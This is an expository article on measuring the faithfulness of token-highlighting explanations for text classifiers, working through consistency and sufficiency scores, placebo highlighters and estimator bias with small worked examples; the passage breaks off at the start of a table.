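# Faithfulness and sufficiency of token-highlighting explanations for text classifiers

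## What token highlights are and what it means for them to be faithful

A token highlight is an explanation of the output of a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into classes such as "positive review" and "negative review". It marks some of the words in a text as the ones that account for the classifier's decision. Some papers call a highlight a rationale, and a procedure that produces highlights is called a highlighter. People want highlights because most modern classifiers are neural networks, and their millions of numerical parameters don't directly show why a particular review was classified as positive.

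A highlight is faithful if the classifier relied on the marked words, and for most purposes only faithful highlights are useful. Researchers have proposed several numerical scores for faithfulness. Some of these scores are high even for highlighters that ignore the classifier, so these highlighters are useful for testing what the scores measure.

### A classifier and one review

*ferret* (Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues, 2022) uses the review "Great movie for a great nap!" to demonstrate a toolkit for comparing explanation methods. A classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. This review has seven tokens, one for each of its six words and one for the exclamation mark.

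The simplest classifier for the job is a bag-of-words linear model. It learns one weight for each word in its vocabulary from labeled reviews, then adds up the weights of the words in a new review, ignoring their order. A sum above zero means "positive". Suppose "great" has a weight of 1.5 and appears twice, "nap" has a weight of −1.0 and appears once, and the other tokens have weights of zero. The sum is 1.5 + 1.5 − 1.0 = 2.0, so the prediction is positive, and anyone who can read the weights can see exactly why. However, the model cannot handle combinations of words. If "not" and "bad" both have negative weights, it scores "not bad" as more negative than either word alone.

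A neural model can do better, because what it computes for each token depends on the tokens around it. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) trained an LSTM, a network that processes a sentence one token at a time, and it classified "This movie is not bad" as positive. The *ferret* demonstration used a transformer, a newer type of network, which gave the nap review a probability of 0.92 for positive, 0.06 for neutral and 0.01 for negative. Most people would read that review as an insult. The transformer got it wrong even though it could take context into account, and anyone using it would want to know which words were responsible.

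### Scores, highlights and rules

One form of explanation is a feature attribution, which gives every token a score. A positive score means that the token pushed the network towards the class in question, and a negative score means that it pushed the network away. The table shows scores from three explainers for the class "positive". SHAP divides the prediction among the tokens by a rule from game theory. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the text. The gradient method measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token's numerical representation.

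| Explainer | Great | movie | for | a | great | nap | ! | Two highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.05 | Great, great |
| LIME | −0.07 | −0.08 | 0.03 | −0.01 | −0.24 | 0.17 | 0.06 | nap, ! |
| Gradient | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.05 | nap, movie |

A highlight is a set of tokens with no numbers attached. Some explainers output one directly, but usually a highlight is derived from scores. The most common way to do this, according to Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, is to keep the k tokens with the highest scores and drop the rest. The last column of the table shows the result for k = 2.

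Papers choose k in different ways. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked evidence, set k for each dataset to the average number of tokens that the human annotators had marked. *ferret* discards tokens with negative scores, tries a range of lengths from 10% to 100% of the tokens, and averages the results. How much a cutoff distorts the explanation depends on the scores. SHAP's scores fall steeply after the second token, from 0.35 to 0.12, so the top two tokens are a fair summary. The gradient scores fall gradually (0.23, 0.17, 0.14, 0.12), so a cutoff after the second token is close to arbitrary.

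The third form is a rule that the prediction is positive if certain words are present. For the nap review, the rule might be "if 'great' occurs, the prediction is positive", which is roughly what Attanasio and colleagues concluded about their network after looking at the SHAP scores. Ribeiro and colleagues call such a rule an anchor. For "This movie is not bad", their method returned "not" and "bad". They required the network to give the same prediction at least 95% of the time when the rule held and the other words varied.

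Unlike a rule, a list of token scores doesn't show which other texts it applies to. LIME gave "not" a positive influence in "This movie is not bad", but a reader who assumed the same for a sentence with "not good" would be wrong about the network. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, treat a highlight as a rule, so marking "great" in one review means proposing "contains 'great'" as a reason for the prediction. That reason can be checked against other reviews containing "great", but it is a stronger claim than some users of highlights intend, since they may mean only that "great" mattered in that one review.

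### Faithfulness and plausibility

The table shows three explainers' scores for the same network's prediction on the same review. According to SHAP, the second "great" pushes the prediction strongly towards positive, while LIME has it pushing away from positive. Their scores don't mean quite the same thing, but the disagreement is still hard to reconcile, and a reader would want to know which explanation to believe.

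Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue against choosing a highlight because it looks right. Their distinction between plausibility and faithfulness has become standard. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either without the other. A highlight of both occurrences of "great" is plausible because people know that "great" is a word of praise, and it would be just as plausible if the model had based its prediction on the exclamation mark instead. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

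Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be part of a test of faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Measuring whether people work better with explanations does not test faithfulness either. They imagine a system that marks random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works.

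A milder version of this occurs in real data. DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME with attention weights on the film reviews in ERASER. Attention weights are numbers inside a network that govern how much each token contributes to the next stage of the computation. Attention's highlights agreed better with the evidence that people had marked, scoring 0.417 against LIME's 0.280 on a scale that runs to 1. But deleting attention's top-ranked tokens had less effect on the network, lowering its confidence by 0.129 on average, compared with 0.187 for LIME's.

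Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as yes-or-no. An explanation is shorter than the process it describes, so it must leave something out, and a determined critic will find inputs where any explainer goes wrong. They ask instead how faithful an explainer is for a given model and task, or on a given region of inputs. All the scores discussed below are also matters of degree.

### Why every score is a proxy

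A direct test of faithfulness would compare the highlight with the model's true reasons. This is possible for the bag-of-words model, because its weights are the reasons, but nobody knows the true reasons for a neural network. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) identifies this missing ground truth as a main obstacle to comparing faithfulness scores.

Researchers therefore test for properties they would expect a faithful explanation to have. Jacovi and Goldberg traced the existing tests to a few assumptions. One is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so explanations should be similar when both the inputs and the decisions are similar. Another is that some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently, so deleting the important parts should change the decision.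 Both assumptions are open to doubt. The words in "not bad" do not contribute independently, and a network may process a review differently once its main words are removed. Even where an assumption holds, these tests are better at exposing unfaithful explanations than at certifying faithful ones, because a single clear failure counts against an explainer, while a proof of faithfulness would have to cover an enormous range of inputs.

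This kind of score is a proxy, so it can fail to reflect what it is meant to measure. The natural way to check for this is to score explanations whose quality is already known.

### Trivial highlighters as placebos

Few explanations are known to be good, but worthless ones are easy to make with a trivial highlighter. It follows a fixed rule without using the model, such as marking the first word, every word, or a random word. Dasgupta and colleagues included the first-word and every-word rules in their experiment for this reason.

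A score that an explainer shares with a trivial highlighter is no evidence that the explainer has found out anything about the model, just as a recovery rate is no evidence for a drug if patients on sugar pills recover as often. ERASER reports an example from FEVER, a dataset of factual claims to check. When the researchers gave the network only the tokens that attention ranked highest, its confidence fell by 0.122 on average. The fall was the same with randomly ranked tokens, so this seemingly modest loss is no evidence for attention's ranking. LIME's tokens did better than random ones, with a fall of only 0.014.

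Research on how readers respond to explanations also uses placebos. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes text that looks explanatory but adds nothing to understanding as "placebic explanations", and its user study compares them with useful explanations and with no explanation. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used language models as stand-ins for readers of energy forecasts. Written explanations made the models more confident but no more accurate, and a placebo condition showed that the extra confidence came from the presence of text, regardless of its content. A trivial highlighter provides the same kind of control for a numerical score.

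*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the idea for explanations that a language model writes in sentences. The tester inserts a word into the input, measures how far the prediction moves, and checks whether the explanation mentions the word. A measure is "α-gameable" if some model can score α on it even though the words its explanations mention are statistically independent of which words moved the prediction. One popular test counts only how often explanations omit a word that changed the prediction. It is gameable up to a perfect score because a model can repeat the whole input as its explanation and so never omit a word, as *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) had pointed out. That paper replaced the count with a correlation between whether the explanation mentions a word and how far the word moves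 the prediction. Such an uninformative explanation can score no higher than zero on this measure.

One can also evaluate the measures themselves. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a measure's diagnosticity as the probability that it ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher. It uses random scores as the less faithful explanation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, extended the method to written explanations. Random text is a poor comparison for these, so they edited facts in a model in order to know which of two explanations matched it. All seven measures they tested often did no better than chance.

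A different control keeps the explainer but replaces the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running an explanation method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, and comparing the results with those for the trained network. This helps identify explainers that find patterns in any network, whereas trivial highlighters help identify scores that rate poor explanations too highly.

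A measure can pass the placebo test by giving a trivial highlighter a bad score and still fail other checks. A trivial highlighter can also be right by luck. Marking only the first word, for example, is perfectly faithful for a classifier that uses only the first word. Marking every word is not false for a model that uses every word, but it is useless because it leaves nothing out. We call an explanation degenerate if it can score well while giving the reader no information about why the model made its decision, whether or not the explanation is false.

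### Two measures called sufficiency

Researchers use "sufficiency" for two different measures. Dasgupta and colleagues define it as the probability that another text to which the explanation applies gets the same prediction, so higher is better. If the highlight is "great", one collects the other reviews that contain "great" and finds the share that the model also classifies as positive. DeYoung and colleagues define it as the fall in the model's confidence when the model is given only the highlighted tokens, so lower is better. For example, one gives the model only the two words "Great great" and checks how far its probability for "positive" drops below 0.92, its probability for the full review. The value is negative if the model becomes more confident with less text.

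Software packages also differ in which definition they use. The toolkit Quantus has a measure named "Sufficiency" that follows Dasgupta and colleagues, where higher scores are better. *ferret* has one that follows DeYoung and colleagues, where lower scores are better. For the nap review, *ferret* gives SHAP 0.09 and LIME 0.53, so SHAP does better. Anyone who mistook those scores for probabilities under Dasgupta and colleagues' definition would pick LIME.

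From here on, "sufficiency" alone means the probability, and "erasure sufficiency" means the fall in confidence. Sufficiency is paired with consistency, the probability that two texts with the same explanation also get the same prediction, and erasure sufficiency is paired with comprehensiveness, the fall in confidence when only the highlighted tokens are deleted.

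## How consistency and sufficiency are defined and estimated

Consistency and sufficiency compare a model's predictions across texts. Computing them requires only a collection of texts, with the model's prediction and the explainer's output for each, and doesn't involve deleting words or looking inside the model. Dasgupta and colleagues define both measures broadly enough to cover decision trees and explanations by similar examples as well as highlights.

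### The definitions

The framework starts with a classifier f, which assigns a prediction f(x) to each text x, and an explainer e, which assigns an explanation e(x) to each text x. For a highlighter, e(x) is the set of highlighted words. A probability distribution μ describes how often each text occurs in practice. A relation A(x, π) is true when the explanation π applies to the text x. This relation must be checkable for any text and any explanation, and it must not depend on the text's true or predicted class.

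To find the consistency at a text x, one collects all the texts that receive exactly the same explanation as x and draws one of them, x′, at random:

consistency at x = Pr(f(x′) = f(x)), where e(x′) = e(x)

Sufficiency uses the same probability but draws x′ from all the texts to which the explanation applies, whatever explanation they received themselves:

sufficiency at x = Pr(f(x′) = f(x)), where A(x′, e(x)) is true

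Dasgupta and colleagues illustrate the difference with a classifier of landscape photographs. Suppose the explanation for predicting "savannah" for one picture is "contains a zebra". Consistency is measured over the other pictures that received this explanation, while sufficiency is measured over every picture with a zebra in it, including one whose own explanation was "contains a baobab tree".

These are the local forms of the measures. The global forms are their averages over texts drawn from μ. When people quote one number for an explainer, they mean the global form.

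### Six short reviews

For an example small enough to work through by hand, suppose the only texts are six equally likely reviews. One highlighter marks a key word in each review, and a trivial highlighter marks the first word. A highlight applies to any review that contains the marked word anywhere.

| | Review | Prediction | Key word | Consistency | Sufficiency | First word | Consistency | Sufficiency |
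|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a great film | + | great | 1 | 2/3 | a | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | a great cast | + | great | 1 | 2/3 | a | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 3 | a dull film | − | dull | 1 | 1 | a | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | not a great film | − | not | 1 | 1 | not | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | the dull plot | − | dull | 1 | 1 | the | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 6 | the film moves | + | moves | 1 | 1 | the | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| | Average | | | 1.00 | 0.89 | | 0.61 | 0.58 |

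The key-word highlighter marks "great" in reviews 1 and 2, which are both positive, and "dull" in reviews 3 and 5, which are both negative. It marks "not" and "moves" in only one review each, so their consistency is trivial. Every local consistency is therefore 1. Sufficiency is lower because "great" also occurs in review 4, where the highlighter marked "not". Two of the three reviews containing "great" are positive, so reviews 1 and 2 score 2/3 each. The other four score 1, and the average is (2/3 + 2/3 + 4)/6 = 0.89.

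The first-word highlighter marks "a" in reviews 1, 2 and 3, of which two are positive and one is negative. The positive reviews each have a consistency of 2/3, and the negative one has 1/3. The highlighter marks "the" in one positive and one negative review, which score 1/2 each, and "not" in one review, which scores 1. The average is 11/18, or 0.61. For sufficiency, the group for "a" also includes review 4, because its second word is "a". The group then has two positive and two negative reviews, so reviews 1, 2 and 3 each score 1/2 and the average falls to 0.58.

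The global score averages over reviews. Pooling all pairs of reviews that share an explanation can give a different score, because it gives more weight to common explanations. For the first-word highlighter, 8 of 14 such pairs agree (counting each order separately and including each review paired with itself), so pooling would give 0.57 instead of 0.61.

Either measure can be higher than the other. With the first-word highlighter, consistency is higher than sufficiency for review 1, lower for review 3, and equal for review 5. A fixed relationship exists only for perfect scores. In *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) treat both properties as all-or-nothing and point out that a fully sufficient explainer is always consistent. An explanation applies to every text that receives it, so if all the texts it applies to have the same prediction, all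 the texts that receive it do too. A consistent explainer is not always sufficient, as the key-word highlighter shows.

No highlighter could reach a sufficiency of 1 on this corpus. Every word of "a great film" also occurs in "not a great film", so any highlight of review 1 applies to review 4, which has the opposite prediction. Weinbauer and colleagues prove that a fully sufficient explainer exists exactly when no text is contained in another text with a different prediction. They also prove that the local sufficiency of a single text is at most 1 minus the share of all texts that contain it but have a different prediction. For review 1 this share is 1/6, so the ceiling is 0.83, and the best available highlights get 0.67. In SST-2, a dataset of phrases from film reviews, they found that 21% of the texts are contained in a text with the opposite label. That figure is unusually high because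 SST-2 includes fragments of its own sentences. Still, a mediocre sufficiency score can be due to the task, so one should know the ceiling before attributing the score to the explainer.

### When a highlight applies to another text

The calculation above counted a highlight as applying wherever its words occur. If the word also had to be in the same position, "A" would apply to reviews 1, 2 and 3 but not to review 4, and the first-word highlighter's sufficiency would rise from 0.58 to 0.61, the same as its consistency. For text, Weinbauer and colleagues instead define an explanation as an unbroken phrase that applies to any text containing it.

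The toolkit Quantus departs further from the original idea. Its sufficiency measure treats an explanation as applying to another input if the distance between the two inputs' explanations is below a chosen threshold, 0.6 by default. It never checks whether the other input has the property in question. Review 4 might therefore not count as a case of "great", because its own explanation is "not". The calculation would then leave out the conflict that lowers the key-word highlighter's score. Sufficiency values from different programs are thus comparable only if the programs use the same rule for when an explanation applies to an input.

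Consistency doesn't require this choice, but it does require deciding when two explanations are the same. This is easy for highlights. Lists of decimal scores must first be rounded or reduced to a few categories, which Quantus does with a function that users can replace. The Quantus documentation lists lower consistency scores as better, although under the definition higher is better.

Faithfulness also depends on the distribution μ. Dasgupta and colleagues note that an explanation of an animal recognizer might reasonably ignore marsupials if people use the system in North America, but not if they use it in Australia. They recommend measuring faithfulness again for each new population. Similarly, a highlighter that scores well on film reviews may not score well on reviews of kitchen knives, where "dull" may predict something else.

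### Consistency as a guessing game

Dasgupta and colleagues define a decoder as a guesser that sees only the explanation, not the text, and has to guess the classifier's prediction. It is given how often each explanation occurs with each prediction. The Gibbs decoder guesses at random in proportion to these frequencies. If 80% of the texts explained by "great" are classified as positive, it guesses "positive" for that explanation 80% of the time. The optimal decoder always guesses the most frequent prediction, which is "positive" in this example.

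Consistency equals the accuracy of the Gibbs decoder. For "great", the decoder is right when the text and the guess are both positive, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8, or both negative, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2, so its accuracy is 0.68. Drawing a second text with the same explanation and checking whether its prediction agrees with the first is equivalent, because the second text's prediction serves as the decoder's guess.

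The optimal decoder is right 80% of the time in this example, so consistency understates how well one could guess. The gap is limited, however. If E_G is the error rate of the Gibbs decoder and E_O that of the optimal decoder, Claim 1 of the paper is

E_O ≤ E_G ≤ 2E_O

To prove the two inequalities, let p₁ be the probability of the most frequent prediction for one explanation, and p₂, p₃, … the probabilities of the others. The Gibbs decoder's accuracy is the sum of the squares of these probabilities. None of them exceeds p₁ and they add up to 1, so the sum of squares is at most p₁, which is the optimal decoder's accuracy. This proves the left inequality. For the right one, the Gibbs error is the sum of the terms pⱼ(1 − pⱼ). The first term is at most 1 − p₁, and the others add up to at most p₂ + p₃ + … = 1 − p₁. The Gibbs error is therefore at most 2(1 − p₁), twice the optimal decoder's error.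 Both inequalities still hold after averaging over explanations.

A consistency of c therefore means that the best possible guesser has an accuracy between c and (1 + c)/2. For the first-word highlighter, c is 0.61, so this accuracy must be between 0.61 and 0.81. The best guesser guesses "positive" for "a", "negative" for "not" and either label for "the", and gets four of the six reviews right, an accuracy of 0.67.

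Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, had already tested explainers by training a simple bag-of-words model to predict a neural classifier's output from the words an explainer selected, and measuring how often the two matched. Their model learns a weight for each word, so it can handle combinations of words it has never seen. The decoder used for consistency instead treats each distinct highlight as a separate symbol with its own table of frequencies.

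They also tried selecting words at random. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, the guesser matched the classifier 67.30% of the time with ten random words, compared with 93.06% with the ten words that had the highest attention weights. On AgNews, a set of news articles, random words did nearly as well as attention (92.38% against 97.59%), presumably because almost any handful of words from a news article reveals its topic. A guesser's success therefore depends heavily on how easily the texts can be classified from a few words.

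Consistency has the same limitation. It measures how much information an explanation gives about the classifier's prediction, and a word can help the decoder recover that prediction without having influenced it.

### The chance level

If explanations are unrelated to predictions, the decoder can only guess each class in proportion to its share of the model's predictions. Its accuracy is then the sum of the squared shares, which is the chance level for consistency. If the model classifies half of the texts as positive and half as negative, the chance level is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If it classifies 90% as positive, the chance level is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The shares of the model's predictions can differ from those of the true labels.

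A method that gives every text the same explanation also scores at chance. All the texts then form a single group, and two texts drawn from it agree with a probability equal to the sum of the squared class shares. For example, a highlighter that never marks anything produces an empty highlight, which applies to every text, so its sufficiency equals its consistency. On the 90/10 data, both are 0.82, which a reader who doesn't know the class shares could mistake for a good result. A consistency of 0.85 on the same data would be only a sixth of the way from chance (0.82) to a perfect score (1).

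True consistency can never be below the chance level. In a two-class task, a group of texts in which a share s is positive has a consistency of s² + (1 − s)². Plotted against s, this is a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at 1/2, so the average consistency at several shares is never less than the consistency at their average share. Dividing texts into groups with different shares can therefore only raise the overall score. Dasgupta and colleagues express the same idea for decision trees with the Gini index, which measures how mixed a group is and equals 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares. Consistency is 1 minus the average Gini index of the groups.

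Sufficiency has no such floor, because a highlighter can choose words that usually go with the opposite prediction. For example, review 4 is negative, but two of the three reviews containing "great" are positive. If the first-word highlighter chose "great" instead of "not" for review 4 and kept its other highlights, that review's local sufficiency would be 1/3. Global sufficiency would fall from 0.58 to 0.47, below the chance level of 0.5, while consistency would stay at 0.61.

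A trivial highlighter doesn't necessarily score at chance. It ignores the model, but the words it marks come from the text, and the text determines the prediction. This is why the first-word highlighter gets 0.61 on the six reviews even though the classes are balanced.

### Estimating the scores from a sample

In practice, one has a sample of n texts from a much larger population. Dasgupta and colleagues use one estimator for both measures. For each sampled text, let N be the number of texts in the sample that match its explanation, including the text itself. For consistency, a match is a text that received the same explanation, and for sufficiency it is a text to which the explanation applies. Let S be the number of these N texts that also have the same prediction. The text then contributes

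(S − 1)/(N − 1) if N is greater than 1, and 0 if N equals 1

and the estimate is the average of the n contributions. Subtracting 1 removes the text from its own comparison group. Otherwise every text would count as evidence for its own explanation, and an explanation that occurred once would get a perfect score.

Now suppose that the six reviews are a sample from a larger population. The contributions are as follows.

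| | Review | Key word | Consistency | Sufficiency | First word | Consistency | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a great film | great | 1 | 1/2 | a | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | a great cast | great | 1 | 1/2 | a | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | a dull film | dull | 1 | 1 | a | 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | not a great film | not | 0 | 0 | not | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | the dull plot | dull | 1 | 1 | the | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | the film moves | moves | 0 | 0 | the | 0 | 0 |
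| | Estimate | | 0.67 | 0.50 | | 0.17 | 0.17 |

For review 1, whose key word is "great", N = 2 and S = 2 for consistency, so the review contributes 1/1. For sufficiency, N = 3 because review 4 also contains "great", while S is still 2, so the review contributes 1/2. "Not" and "moves" each occur in only one review, so reviews 4 and 6 contribute zero to both estimates. The final estimates are 4/6 for consistency and 3/6 for sufficiency.

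When the explanation highlights the first word, N = 3 for "a" in the consistency estimate. The two positive reviews have S = 2 and contribute 1/2 each, while review 3 has S = 1 and contributes nothing. Reviews 5 and 6 share "the" but have different classes, so they also contribute nothing, and the estimate is 1/6. For sufficiency, "a" matches four reviews, two of each class. Reviews 1, 2 and 3 contribute 1/3 each, so this estimate is also 1/6.

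Reviews 5 and 6 get zero because the first-word highlighter's explanation failed a comparison, while Review 4 gets zero because there was nothing to compare it with. An explanation seen only once could have any local score in the wider population, so the estimator counts it as zero. This prevents explanations that nobody could check from raising an explainer's score. However, it also makes the estimate equal to the share of texts with at least one match multiplied by the average agreement among those texts. For consistency, this is 5/6 × 0.2 for the first-word highlighter and 4/6 × 1, or about 0.67, for the key-word highlighter. Someone who saw only the 0.67 could not tell whether agreement was perfect on two thirds of the texts or averaged two thirds with every text matched.

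The estimate can also fall below the chance level, although true consistency never does. A constant explanation gets (3 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 0.4 on these six reviews because they are evenly split, so each review agrees with only two of the other five. This effect averages out over many random samples, but the loss from unmatched explanations does not.

Theorem 2, in the paper's appendix, gives the exact size of that loss. If an explanation applies to a share q of the population, the probability that none of the other n − 1 sampled texts matches it is (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹, and the estimator loses that fraction of the explanation's true score on average. (For consistency, q is the share of texts that receive the explanation.) For example, if a highlight matches one review in 1,000, a review with that highlight in a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of matching none of the other 999. If its true local score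 is 1, its estimated score is 0.63 on average. The estimates are therefore too low on average, and the error is largest for explainers that mark rare words.

Later users have sometimes missed this. *DISCRET* (2024), which presents a system that explains treatment effect estimates with rules, calls the estimator unbiased. It reports nearly 100% consistency for its own rules and extremely low values for most other explainers. Its rules select groups of similar cases and derive the prediction from the group, so cases with the same rule get the same prediction by design. The low values for the other explainers are harder to interpret, since they could come from cases that shared an explanation but got different predictions, or from explanations that rarely repeated.

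### How many texts are needed

Theorem 1 of Dasgupta and colleagues limits the mean-squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the true score. Let p(π) be the share of texts that receive the explanation π, and q(π) the share that match it. Then

mean-squared error ≤ 4/n + ( Σ p(π) exp(−(n − 1) q(π)) )²

where the sum is over all explanations. The term 4/n limits the variance, the part of the error due to the luck of the draw. The squared sum limits the bias, the systematic underestimate from unmatched explanations. Common explanations add almost nothing to it, because the exponential shrinks quickly as q(π) grows. With 1,000 texts, the variance term is only 0.004, so a large error has to come from bias.

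The proof of the variance term relies on the claim that replacing one sampled text changes the estimate by at most 4/n. This is true for consistency, because each text belongs to only one group, but for sufficiency one text can match many explanations. For example, a sample might contain 100 one-word positive reviews, all different, and one long positive review that contains all 100 words. Each short review's highlight matches the long review, so the estimated sufficiency is 1. If a one-word review with a new word replaces the long one, no highlight has a match and the estimate drops to 0, although the 4/n limit is about 0.04. This example is extreme, but long reviews do contain many words that are highlighted in other reviews, so the limit is doubtful for sufficiency.

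Corollary 1 turns the theorem into a sample size. If the explainer has K possible explanations, the mean-squared error is at most ε once

n ≥ K × (12/ε) × log(3/ε)

with the natural logarithm. For 400 possible explanations and an ε of 0.1, this is 400 × 120 × 3.40, or about 163,000 texts. A mean-squared error of 0.1 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.3, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. Reducing the typical error to 0.1 means setting ε to 0.01, and the requirement grows to 2.7 million texts.

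The corollary's bound is very loose. For consistency, it requires 163,000 texts, but Theorem 1 itself implies that about 490 are enough. The expression p × exp(−(n − 1)p) is at most 0.37/(n − 1) for any p, so the total bias from 400 explanations is at most 147/(n − 1). With 490 texts, that is 0.30. Squaring it and adding 4/490 gives just under 0.1.

In an experiment on census records, Dasgupta and colleagues used decision trees as both model and explainer, so the true scores were 1. The largest tree had 2,048 leaves, each a possible explanation, and the estimate reached 0.9 with 4,300 records. The corollary would require about 14 million records for an error of that size. It is still useful in practice because it shows that the number of texts needs to grow only in proportion to the number of distinct explanations. An explainer that reuses a few hundred highlights can therefore be checked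 with relatively few texts, while one that produces a new highlight for almost every text may be impossible to check.

Checking a single explanation is easy with enough texts that match it. By a standard inequality for averages, about 150 matching texts are enough to estimate a local score to within 0.1 with 90% probability. But matching texts can be hard to find. If one review in 1,000 has the right highlight, finding 150 means searching about 150,000 reviews.

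Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, reach a similar result for numerical data. They define an explanation as a region around the input and a simple rule that should match the model inside that region. If the rule is "the prediction is the same everywhere here", its error rate is 1 minus the local sufficiency. An auditor sees only a sample of inputs, predictions and explanations, and has to estimate how many of the explanations have an error rate above some tolerance. They prove that, for any auditing method, the number of inputs required is roughly inversely proportional to the share of the data in the smallest region. Their theorem assumes continuous measurements and doesn't transfer directly to words, but rare highlights create the same obstacle. They conclude that for complex data an outside auditor would need more access to the model than a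 list of decisions and explanations.

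## Four highlighters compared on movie reviews

Dasgupta and colleagues tested their estimator on rt-polarity, a public collection of 10,433 movie review snippets, each about one sentence long, with 15,888 different words in total. They turned each review into a bag of words and trained a linear model, whose reasons can be read from its weights, on 80% of the reviews. They used the remaining 2,087 or so to compare four highlighters.

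Top Coefficient marks the word with the largest weight in the model, positive or negative. It is a white-box method, meaning it needs access to the model's weights. Anchors, the rule-finding method of Ribeiro and colleagues, uses only the model's outputs. The other two highlighters are trivial. First Word marks the first word of every review, and All Words marks the whole review.

The table gives the averages over five samples of 1,000 reviews. The uniqueness column reports how varied each highlighter's explanations are.

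| Highlighter | Consistency | Sufficiency | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Coefficient | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| First Word | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| All Words | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The standard deviation between samples was at most 0.01. This slightly understates the uncertainty, because the five samples of 1,000 came from the same 2,087 reviews, and any two share about 480 on average. Samples of entirely new reviews would vary roughly 1.4 times as much, which is still small compared with the gaps between the highlighters.

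Dasgupta and colleagues expected this ranking. Top Coefficient uses complete knowledge of the model, Anchors is designed to be faithful without that knowledge, and they describe First Word as close to a random explainer. All Words gets zero because no review's full text recurs in the sample, although its true score under both definitions is 1.

### Why the first word scores below chance

The rt-polarity collection has about as many positive reviews as negative ones. If the model's predictions are also balanced, a highlight that reveals nothing about them should have a consistency of about 0.5. True consistency is never below chance, so 0.37 appears too low to be the true value.

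The rest of the shortfall comes from reviews whose first word began no other review in the sample, because those reviews count as zero. If agreement among the other reviews is about one half, they must make up 0.37/0.5, or 0.74, of the sample. That leaves about 260 of every 1,000 reviews with a unique first word. The paper doesn't report this number, which is inferred from the published average. The true number could be higher if first words carry some information about the prediction. It is unlikely to be much lower, because with two classes the agreement can fall below one half only by chance.

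Dasgupta and colleagues present the experiment partly as evidence that their estimator gives random explanations low scores. But a highlighter that marked nothing would have scored about 0.5, because every review would have the same empty highlight. That is 0.13 above First Word and only 0.04 below Anchors. First Word was therefore a fairly easy placebo to beat on consistency.

First Word's sufficiency is 0.48, much closer to one half than its consistency. A word that opens only one review often occurs in the middle of others, which count as matches for sufficiency. If the agreement is again about one half, 96% of the reviews had a match, compared with 74% for consistency. The 96% figure is less certain, because the agreement for sufficiency can be below one half. But one half is a good guess for very common words such as "the", because the reviews containing them make up a large part of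 the sample and probably divide into positive and negative much as the whole sample does.

Dasgupta and colleagues must have let a highlight apply to any review containing the marked word, regardless of its position, which is the natural choice for a bag-of-words model. If they had required the word to be in the same position, First Word's two scores would be identical rather than 0.37 and 0.48.

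### What the uniqueness column counts

The paper defines uniqueness as "the fraction of test data whose explanations were unique". This cannot mean, as it seems to, the share of reviews whose highlight occurs only once in the sample. Those reviews contribute nothing to the consistency estimate, so a uniqueness of 0.50 would limit Top Coefficient's consistency to 0.50, and it scored 0.69. The appendix has many similar cases. For example, SHAP scores cut to one decimal place on a dataset of heart patients have a uniqueness of 0.70 and a consistency of 0.48, but this reading would allow a consistency of at most 0.30.

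The numbers do fit if uniqueness is the number of distinct explanations divided by the number of texts. Under that definition, Top Coefficient used about 500 different words to explain 1,000 reviews, while Anchors used about 440 different highlights and First Word about 390. All Words gets 1.0 on either reading. Two figure captions in the same paper also refer to the number of unique explanations, which sounds like a count of distinct ones. The paper never states this definition, so this is an inference.

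The two readings lead to different conclusions when we correct a consistency score for missing matches. On the obvious reading, 44% of the reviews explained by Anchors had no match, and dividing 0.54 by the remaining 0.56 gives an agreement of 0.96. Anchors would then be nearly perfect on the reviews that had a match. On the distinct-count reading, we can conclude from the published numbers only that this agreement is at most 0.96.

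The next table gives the full range for each highlighter. Each unmatched review accounts for one distinct highlight, and the matched reviews account for at least one more, so there must be fewer unmatched reviews than distinct highlights. The average agreement cannot exceed 1, and for two classes it should not be below 0.5.

| Highlighter | Distinct highlights per 1,000 reviews | Reviews without a match | Agreement among the rest |
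|---|---|---|---|
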